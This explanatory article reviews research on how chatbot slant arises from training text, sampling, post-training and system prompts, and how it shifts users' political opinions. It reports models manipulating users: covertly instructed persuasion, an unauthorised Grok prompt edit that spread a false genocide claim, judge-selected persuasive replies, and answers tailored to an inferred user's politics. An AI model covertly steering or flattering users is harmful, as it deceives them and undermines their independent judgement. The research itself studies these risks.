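# How slanted training text reaches chatbot users' opinions

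## How a chatbot turns opinionated text into answers, and how opinion change is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the UK may have used conversational AI to inform their vote. The models learn from a very large body of human writing, much of it opinionated, and their answers can have a slant, a consistent tilt towards one side of a disputed question. Researchers disagree about how this affects readers. Some expect opinions to drift unnoticed, some worry more about deliberate steering by whoever controls the chatbot, some find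 that chatbots pull people towards expert opinion, and some think that ordinary use changes very little.

### Learning the proportions in the text

Training starts with pretraining. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible token, which is a word or a fragment of one). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to slightly raise the probability of the word the human author wrote.

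These adjustments are based on a score called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat pretraining as fitting a probability distribution. In their account, the optimal model's probabilities equal those of its training text.

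A toy example shows why. Suppose the training text holds many accounts of one night of unrest, identical up to the point where the writer names the event. The next word is "riot" in 70% of them and "uprising" in 30%. If the model gives "riot" a probability of q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The minimum is 0.61, at q = 0.7, the only point where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. A model that gave "riot" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time "uprising" appeared. The loss therefore penalises both overstating and understating the majority, and pretraining by itself gives no reason to expect the minority word to disappear.

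Long passages of real text rarely repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar contexts, and Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data. The 70% also applies to only one context, so a question that mentions martyrs would raise the odds of "uprising". The figure is a share of texts and may differ from the share of people, because a few prolific outlets can outweigh a large public that writes little.

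Opinions, unlike the event in the example, seldom depend on one word. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a model with this kind of training will often be calibrated over the meanings of whole answers as well as over single words. "Calibrated" means that answers with a stated probability of 70% match the data about 70% of the time. The prediction applies only to questions like those in the training data, and only when the model can tell from the question how its own answers will be distributed. Within those limits, what holds for the word "riot" can also hold for a view that writers express in many ways.

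### From proportions to a single answer

To write an answer, the software draws words at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling. If "riot" has a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative has 0.3, the probability of "riot" becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.84.

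| Temperature | "riot" | "uprising" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A majority of seven in ten has become a monopoly, although nobody added an opinion and the model's knowledge of the text has not changed. Longer answers make the effect stronger. Suppose that an answer contains five loaded word choices, each split 70/30 and each independent of the others. At a temperature of 1, about 17% of answers would use the majority word all five times. At 0.5 the figure is 43%, and at 0 it is every answer. (In practice the choices are not independent, because a model that has just written "riot" is more likely to go on to "mob".)

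Post-training, which happens before anyone sets the temperature, can have a similar effect. It turns the pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, gives the usual order: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. Ceron and colleagues put Olmo 3's main pretraining collection at about 4 terabytes and its fine-tuning examples at 3 gigabytes. They classed about 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining collections they sampled as politically left- or right-leaning, compared with roughly 2.5% in post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of the collections.

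Ratings can narrow what a model writes because human raters systematically prefer familiar, typical text, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows mathematically that rewarding text to which the original model already assigned a high probability is equivalent to changing that model's temperature. If raters' preference for typical text were strong enough to square the probabilities, "riot" would have a probability of 0.84 even at a temperature of 1, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise it to 0.97. This example is idealised, since real raters also reward many other things.

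Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was choosing whichever option had the higher percentage rather than always favoring A. Yet when they asked it to describe the split in one reply, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. In OLMo-2, an earlier open model, they measured the distance between the requested and actual splits, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance grew with each later stage of training, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44.

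Raising the temperature does not seem to help much. Jang and colleagues calculated that some of their tasks would need a temperature near 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but the interface allows at most 2. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), two post-trained models that had also learned from survey data gave nearly the same narrow spread of answers at every temperature from 0 to 1. Neither result directly tests the toy example. Jang and colleagues stated the split in the prompt, whereas the toy model learns it from text, and the pretrained models in their comparison were also unreliable samplers. Still, both results are in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

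Two more inputs affect the answer when someone uses the chatbot. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. It shifts the model's probabilities without retraining. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, recall that xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. They distinguish latent bias, which is slant that nobody requested in a model's default answers, from prompted bias, which arises because someone told the model to take a side. A model that uses the word "riot" by default shows latent bias. If it uses the word because its operator told it in the system prompt to defend the police, the bias is prompted. The wording may be identical in both cases,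 so a reader cannot tell from the answer which kind of bias produced it.

A chatbot's answers can also pick up slant from web search, because the software places the pages it fetches in the model's input. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models a question along with three news articles on the same event, from left-, centre- and right-leaning outlets. They used an automated labeller, which agreed only moderately with human judges, to mark the facts in each article that might sway a reader. The eight models in their largest comparison included between 41% and 66% of each side's slanted facts in their answers, so balancing the sources did not remove the slant.

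Someone who reads ten accounts of the unrest in a library can see that seven named authors call it a riot and three call it an uprising, while a chatbot user sees only one word. The model's weights reflect these proportions but don't record who wrote what, and the sampling step drops the minority word. Links to sources help only users who follow them, and Lai and colleagues point out that users typically see the final answer and not the competing accounts behind it. The answer also reads smoothly, and people tend to treat ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth. The model may well retain information about the split, as it did when Jang and colleagues asked for a description, but users have to think to ask for it.

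### Four forms of slant

Word choice is only one way for an answer to lean. Take an invented case: dockers in a port city march against a wage cut, some of them burn eleven warehouses, and police shoot four marchers dead. An answer can lean against the dockers in any of these ways:

- Stance: the answer passes judgement outright, as in "The dockers had no excuse for what they did."
- Emphasis: all the facts are there, but the fire gets four sentences and the deaths get half of one.
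- Wording: "a mob ran riot", where another writer would have put "a crowd rose up".
- Omission: the wage cut never comes up, and the march seems to start from nowhere.

Researchers usually use the term "framing" for the choice of which true facts to emphasize and how to word them.

None of these answers has to contain a false statement. If the answer put the number of dead at forty, a fact-checker with access to the police records could correct that error, but the same fact-checker could approve every sentence of the emphasis example and leave its slant in place. Errors don't have to be slanted either, since a wrong date for the march favours nobody. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-sentence example of slant without error. The sentence says that a speech was well received and that it contained controversial claims. Reversing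 the order of those two points changes the impression without changing the facts.

Phan and colleagues list 38 such techniques, from cherry-picking to scare quotes, and observe that each is defensible on its own. The slant often becomes visible only when someone compares many answers. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a long catalogue of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

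Researchers disagree about whether a model is biased when it takes a stance. Phan and colleagues do not count a strong opinion as bias in itself, provided the model applies the same standard to both sides. OpenAI is stricter. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, and its five types of bias, as The Decoder reported, include presenting political opinions as the model's own, even if the model is even-handed elsewhere. The stricter definition suits a study of readers, because a user who asks one question about the dockers gets one verdict, and consistency across other topics does not balance it. In Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company's researchers name personal opinions, lopsided coverage and charged language as the most common forms of bias in their own tests, which is close to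 the list above.

### Measuring a change of opinion

Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether slanted answers change readers' opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each person rated an obscure policy on a seven-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. They made one version liberal and another conservative by attaching hidden text to every message. The control group used the third version, which had no partisan instruction.

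People who choose a conservative chatbot probably differ from people who choose a liberal one, and any later gap in their opinions might reflect those differences. Randomly assigning people to chatbots makes the groups alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the chatbot.

The result is always a difference from the control group, and a control can have a slant of its own. Fisher and colleagues found that their supposedly neutral model moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction on policies that liberals tend to favour. The liberal version showed no additional effect, but it may still have influenced the people who used it. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as their control, so their figures describe how GPT-4o's summaries compare with Wikipedia rather than with a perfectly neutral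 history.

An experiment with several topics, groups and outcome questions allows many comparisons, and a few will look impressive by luck. To guard against this, researchers can preregister their study by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then check whether the headline result is the one the researchers set out to test. Shu and colleagues preregistered their experiment, which had 1,912 participants.

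Studies report their results on different scales. This invented example shows how to convert between them. Two groups rate a policy from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, and the group that used the slanted chatbot averages 54. The standard deviation (SD) of individual ratings, the usual measure of their spread, is 20.

- On the original scale, the effect is 4 points.
- On a scale from 1 to 5, which has four steps, the same shift is 4% of the range, or 0.16 of a step.
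- The standardised effect is the difference divided by the spread: 4 / 20 = 0.20 SD.
- In percentage points, the effect is about 8. If the answers follow a bell curve, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to 58%.

The last conversion depends on where people start. If 90% of the control group already supported the policy, the same 0.20 SD would raise support to only about 93%, a gain of 3 percentage points. The standardised effect also depends on how much participants' opinions vary. If they mostly agreed with one another and the SD was 10, the same 4-point change would count as 0.40 SD. A large standardised effect can therefore reflect similar opinions among participants rather than a persuasive chatbot.

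Real effects can be smaller than the invented one. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, people who read GPT-4o's default summaries ended up 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than people who read Wikipedia, equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The standardised effect was 0.14, which implies an SD of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. If the study's four groups were roughly equal in size, the margin of error puts the effect between about 0.01 and 0.27 SD, so the data are much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a negligible one.

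All these figures describe opinions soon after exposure. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and their participants' opinions may have drifted back by the following week. A follow-up survey asks the same people the same questions days or months later. If the hypothetical 4-point gap had shrunk to 1 point by then, three quarters of the effect would have faded. However, some participants never return, and if more drop out of one group than another, the groups may no longer be as comparable as random assignment made them.

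## The view that slanted default answers shift opinions unnoticed

Someone who asks a chatbot about an old strike usually just wants to know what happened, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them of anything. Some researchers think that such answers move opinions all the same. Their argument has four steps:

1. The text that models learn from is slanted.
2. Models reproduce that slant in their default answers.
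3. The way a chatbot presents an answer hides the slant.
4. Readers' opinions move in the direction of the slant.

Any of these links could hold without the next. Post-training could remove a slant that pretraining put in, for instance, and a reader could miss the slant in an answer and still keep the same opinion. Most of the evidence concerns one link at a time, often with a slant that the experimenters supplied. Only a few experiments cover every step from a model's own default answer to a reader's opinion.

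### Where the argument comes from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made most of this case more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They start with who writes the web. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, the developers trained a filter to keep pages resembling that earlier collection, so the tastes of one site's users carried over into a much larger body of text. The makers of another big collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words concern sex, and Bender and colleagues expected the rule to remove pages by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography. (State media can enter such collections too, which gives governments a way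 in.)

Some researchers predicted that models would "reproduce and even amplify" the biases in their training text. Their examples include slurs and contested word choices, such as "undocumented immigrants" or "illegal immigrants". A word filter can catch slurs, but no filter can make the choice between those two terms neutral.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder". When people read fluent text, they picture an author with beliefs and intentions, even when a model wrote it and no person is responsible for the words. Readers have a reason to discount a dockers' union pamphlet about a march, because the union has a stake in how the march is seen, but they see no obvious interest behind a chatbot's paragraph about the same march.

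Bender and colleagues mostly feared that models would spread hostility towards marginalised groups. But most tests of American chatbots since then have found a liberal lean, and Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the training collections they sampled. The four steps do not depend on the direction of the slant, but the mismatch suggests that we can't reliably guess a chatbot's politics from who uses Reddit. Later training may also matter more than the raw text.

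Findings from psychology also suggest that slanted answers could shift opinions. People form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable, a habit that begins in early childhood. Human speakers reveal their doubts when they say "I think", pause or correct themselves, but a chatbot's answer may contain none of these signs. People also tend to ask questions when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to influence. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence less weight. Repetition strengthens belief as well, so a framing that appears in many answers could influence readers more than one they meet once. These findings come mostly from other settings, so they make the argument plausible but don't measure how much a chatbot's slant changes people's opinions.

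Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, and his co-authors gave the argument its present form by asking what happens when the answers are accurate. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound if somebody frequently engages with chatbots for factual information". He contrasts Wikipedia's openness about how its editors write entries with the opaque development of chatbots, and calls the power this gives AI companies over opinion "an unsettling thought".

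### Two half-forgotten protests

His group's experiment, which Shu and colleagues published in March 2026, comes closest to testing the view directly. The 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, read about two little-known events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, and universities later set up ethnic studies departments.

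One group read Wikipedia's summaries. A second read GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the researchers told the model only to act as a "historian and teacher". The other two groups read summaries that the model wrote in the role of someone with liberal or conservative opinions, which the researchers drew from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

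| Summary | Mean opinion | Standardised effect, compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the results were similar for each event. The deliberately liberal summaries had a small effect, and the default summaries had a very small one, about half as large. A randomly chosen reader of a default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time.

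The gap between the liberal and conservative summaries is more impressive, at 0.31 points, or roughly 0.4 SD. The same model wrote both kinds of summary about the same events, and we can interpret the gap without deciding whether Wikipedia is neutral. This is good evidence that framing alone can shift readers' opinions.

The choice of obscure events probably made the framing more effective. A reader who has never heard of the Seattle strike has no other account to compare with the summary, and the same framing might have much less effect in an article about abortion. But the questions that followed were about strikes and curricula in general, and many participants must already have had opinions on those.

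### How much weight the default effect can bear

When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect in any of the three groups. The liberal summaries did, adding between 0.18 and 0.21 points in each. (The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, possibly because the model's own leanings worked against the instruction and weakened the text.)

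Sample size explains part of this. If the conditions and the ideological groups were each about equal in size, a comparison within one group has about 160 people per condition, and a true effect of 0.14 SD would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for no effect with the evidence for some effect, and it found moderate support for no effect in all three groups. This is evidence against the default effect, but its strength depends on which effect sizes the analysis treated as likely beforehand. If those were mostly large, the analysis would tend to favor no effect even when there was a tiny one.

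Wikipedia may lean too. The midpoint between the scores of those who read the liberal summaries and those who read the conservative ones is about 3.52. Readers of the default summaries scored about 0.05 points above it, and Wikipedia readers scored about 0.05 below. Measured from this midpoint, the two sources lean equally far in opposite directions, and GPT-4o accounts for only half of the effect. But the midpoint may not be neutral either, because the conservative instruction may have worked less well than the liberal one.

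The researchers tested only two events and one model to get precise estimates. In supplementary analyses, they had GPT-4o summarise many similar events, including race riots against Black people and protests against unions, and found that its default summaries usually had a liberal framing. The framing persisted when they replaced the "historian and teacher" instruction with a simpler one. These results reasonably address the worry that the two events were unusual, at least for the model's output. They don't show whether the extra summaries would change readers' opinions, or whether newer models write the same way. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

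### Voters and search pages

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had already tried something similar in *Hidden Persuaders*, with 935 registered US voters, while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. They first measured the slant of 18 models. The models refused to answer questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's. In simulated elections, 16 of the 18 voted for Biden every time.

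Next, 695 of the voters discussed the two candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The other 240, the control group, wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot. To measure changes, the researchers asked participants to divide 100% between the two candidates according to how far they leaned towards each. Among those who used a chatbot, Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%:

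- Trump supporters went from 8.1% to 10.6%.
- Neutral participants went from 50% to 54.2%.
- Biden supporters stayed at 93.1%.

Compared with the control group, the chatbots increased support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People tend to remember a larger figure, the growth of Biden's lead in the sample from 0.7% to 4.6%. It is larger because it assigns each participant wholly to the candidate they lean towards, so a neutral voter who shifts from 50% to 51% counts as one more Biden voter.

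Potter and colleagues did not tell the models whom to favour, so the direction of the slant came from the models themselves. But the system prompt told them to include their own subjective thoughts about the candidates' policies in every reply, and to keep that instruction secret. An ordinary chatbot asked about tariffs would not normally give a voter its personal view of Trump five times in a row. The experiment therefore falls somewhere between latent and prompted bias, and it probably overstates the effect of default answers.

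The size of the slant also did not predict the size of the effect. GPT-4 Turbo, the least pro-Biden of the three models, had the largest effect relative to the control group, although Llama 3, the most pro-Biden, had the largest effect among neutral voters. Many Trump supporters noticed the slant and complained about it, and one wrote that "the crap the AI spouted (though well spoken)" had made them like Biden even less. Still, a slanted chatbot does seem to be more persuasive when users don't notice the slant. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a warning that the chatbot leaned towards the other party cut its persuasive effect by 23% or 28%, depending on how strong the warning was.

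Search pages are closer to how people look things up. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with pages without a summary, summaries stressing benefits made attitudes 0.25 SD more favorable, and those stressing harms made them 0.27 SD less favorable. Only the harm summaries significantly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, and the benefit summaries had a larger effect on people who knew less about the topic.

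These effects are close to the 0.28 SD of the liberal history summaries, and in both cases the researchers chose the slant. So a couple of paragraphs in an informative tone, with no open attempt at persuasion, can shift attitudes by about a quarter of an SD. Attitudes also shifted in experiments where people wrote with slanted autocomplete suggestions. We can't tell from these experiments whether a model's default answers are slanted enough to have this effect.

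The same limit applies to *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment from August 2026. Participants had three to five exchanges with an AI policy assistant about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one, and which many Americans have never used. The researchers independently varied whether the assistant drew on sources for or against the reform and whether its tone was neutral or heavily flattering. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

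That fits the health experiment, where unfamiliarity also made the benefit summaries more effective. The findings on trust conflict, however. People who trusted AI more were less susceptible to the slanted sources in the voting experiment, but more susceptible to the slanted summaries in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people, did increase susceptibility in the voting experiment. Perhaps that belief matters more than a general liking for the technology.

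### Chatbots left to themselves

The most serious challenge to the view comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They used survey questions to find the most liberal and most conservative models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each topic, usually after a three-minute conversation with a model. Some models had a system prompt telling them to argue for their side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

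The researchers detected no persuasive effect from the models that behaved naturally. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (1 means no effect) and a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. Telling the models to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

This result can be reconciled with the history experiment, although the two appear to conflict. A standard formula converts the 0.14 SD that Shu and colleagues found into an odds ratio of about 1.29, which is outside the interval. But their margin of error extended down to 0.01 SD, and a true effect between 0.01 and about 0.09 SD would be consistent with both experiments. The comparison is rough, since one experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia and the other compared conservative models with liberal ones. If it is roughly right, a single default answer has an even smaller effect than the history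 experiment suggested.

It is also unclear whether the unsteered models' slant failed to shift opinions or barely appeared in the conversations. Conversations with these models ended on the model's supposed side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the steered ones. A model that picks the liberal option when a survey forces it to choose may show little of that preference in an open conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also put 1,019 political questions from real ChatGPT users to five other models, and had three AI judges rate the answers along with ChatGPT's original replies. All three judges gave valid ratings for 883 of the questions. On those, the panel rated between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral, though the judges agreed with one another only moderately. The remaining answers leaned liberal more often than conservative for every model.

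The slant may also depend on who is asking. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), adding a cue that the user was a conservative Republican moved six models' survey answers 28 to 62 percentage points to the right, which put all six on the Republican side. A cue that the user was a progressive Democrat changed much less. If models tailor their answers to a liberal user by default, part of their measured slant comes from that tailoring. Conservatives who reveal their politics would then get different answers, and people on both sides would probably become surer of what they already think rather than drift in one direction.

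Karell's point about compounding still stands, because these experiments all measured opinions after a single session. Suppose that each answer moves a reader 0.1 points and half of any shift fades before the next answer. The total effect is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which levels off at 0.2. If nothing faded, ten answers could move the reader a whole point, and if everything faded between answers, the effect would never exceed 0.1. We can't tell from a single session which of these cases is right, but an eight-week field experiment comes closer to answering that.

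Opponents of the view reject different steps in its argument. Those who expect ordinary use to change opinions very little can accept that models are slanted but deny that readers adopt the slant. People who worry more about deliberate steering agree that slanted answers can shift readers' opinions, but doubt that models reproduce enough slant by default to matter. Those who think chatbots draw users towards expert opinion object to the word "slanted". If a model has learned from its training text what the evidence supports, they would say that a reader who moves towards its answer has become better informed.

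## The view that deliberate steering is the greater danger

Aldahoul and colleagues detected persuasion only when they told chatbots to argue for a side, not when the chatbots behaved naturally. People who worry most about deliberate steering use contrasts like this to argue that a model's own leanings matter less than who controls its post-training and who writes its system prompt, because those people choose which way the model leans and how strongly it argues. Developers can steer a model through post-training, operators can steer it through the system prompt, and anyone who downloads an open model can do both.

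### An edit to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X, where users can summon it by tagging it in a post. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things, including baseball. In some replies it wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. (There is no such genocide.)

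xAI explained the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt early that morning, without authorisation, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It published Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit them without review.

Nobody measured whether Grok changed any opinions, and the replies were so out of place that they probably persuaded few people. But the episode shows how little effort steering takes. One edit, with no retraining, put a political message in front of a large public within hours. Users caught it because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. If the instruction had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa, it would have been much harder to spot. Publishing the system prompt also does not expose a slant that a developer added through post-training.

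### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of the effects of such instructions, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model to win each person over to a particular side on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The reported total is 76,977 participants, but this includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 individuals. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

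Across all conditions, the models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points, while the default history summaries in the experiment by Shu and colleagues moved readers by the equivalent of 2.5 points. The true gap is probably smaller, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with the position the model had argued for, whereas Shu and colleagues asked about related issues that the summaries did not argue about.

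The researchers varied several features of the chatbots to see which ones made them more persuasive:

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o, compared with the older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Persuasion post-training of open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion post-training of commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
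| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The study's best-known figures, that post-training increased persuasion by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, are relative increases. The 27% comes from comparing two instructions. Opinions moved 8.3 points when the researchers told models only to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 points when the instruction was to supply facts and evidence. The 51% is the upper end of a range, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes it as the advantage of chatbots with special training in persuasion over those without it. The average gain for the two Llama models was about a third.

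The post-training method that worked used a second model as a judge. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the software sent the one the judge scored highest. If the candidates' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the judge ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than the average reply, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The gain depends on how much the candidates differ, which may explain why commercial models, whose replies seem more uniform, benefited so little. The researchers also trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, but this didn't significantly increase persuasion.

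With the judge's help, Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so effective steering isn't limited to large companies. But large companies may still have an advantage. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what changed.

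Personalisation had surprisingly little effect on persuasion. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and their explanation of it, and in later experiments added details such as age, party and ideology. No version raised persuasion by more than 1 point. Someone trying to steer opinions therefore has little need for private data about users, and can get most of the effect by giving every user the same kind of argument.

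Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, and it was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the model's side.

Much of the effect fades within a month. A month after talking with GPT-4o, one group's shift had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and another's from 9.0 to 3.8, so between 36% and 42% remained. Other participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead, and their shift was 6.1 points at first and 3.0 after a month. The first group's lead over these readers therefore shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2, though the estimate for the message has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. These figures cover only people who returned for the follow-up. If the results are typical, experiments that stop after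 one session exaggerate the lasting advantage of a debating chatbot over a short written message.

### Whether facts do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful changes all raised information density, their term for the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values persuaded people less than supplying facts did, and the moral appeals persuaded them less than using no strategy.

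The 500 most persuasive conversations averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall. At the slope of 0.30 points per claim, density could explain roughly 5 points of the 6.5-point gap.

This is reasonable evidence that density causes persuasion, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. But they did not randomise the number of claims. An instruction to use facts can also change a model's tone, structure and apparent confidence, and any of these could explain part of the effect. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anywhere from quite weak to nearly perfect.

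In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) assigned 19,145 Americans to a control condition, a campaign video or one of seven leading models of 2025, which argued about a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first of their two experiments, the exact information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used gave no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. On immigration, the information prompt moved 19.6% of people and the plain instruction moved 21.0%. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9% and 13.3%.

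The averages don't show the differences between models. With the information prompt, GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok became slightly more persuasive, but those gains are within the margin of error. The solid findings are that the prompt didn't make models more persuasive in general and that it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

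Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not related to opinion change. The best predictor was a call to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a representative. This relationship may partly reflect reverse causation, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems to agree.

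Perhaps facts help when everything else stays the same, but telling some models to concentrate on them makes those models drop other persuasive techniques. GPT-5 made unusually many calls to action under the plain prompt. Newer models may also supply plenty of facts without being told to. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models that were barred from using facts, offers some support for the importance of facts. But Chen and colleagues point out that this restriction may simply make a model worse at conversation. The density of facts is probably one cause of opinion change, but someone trying to steer opinion can't count on a prompt for more facts to work with every model.

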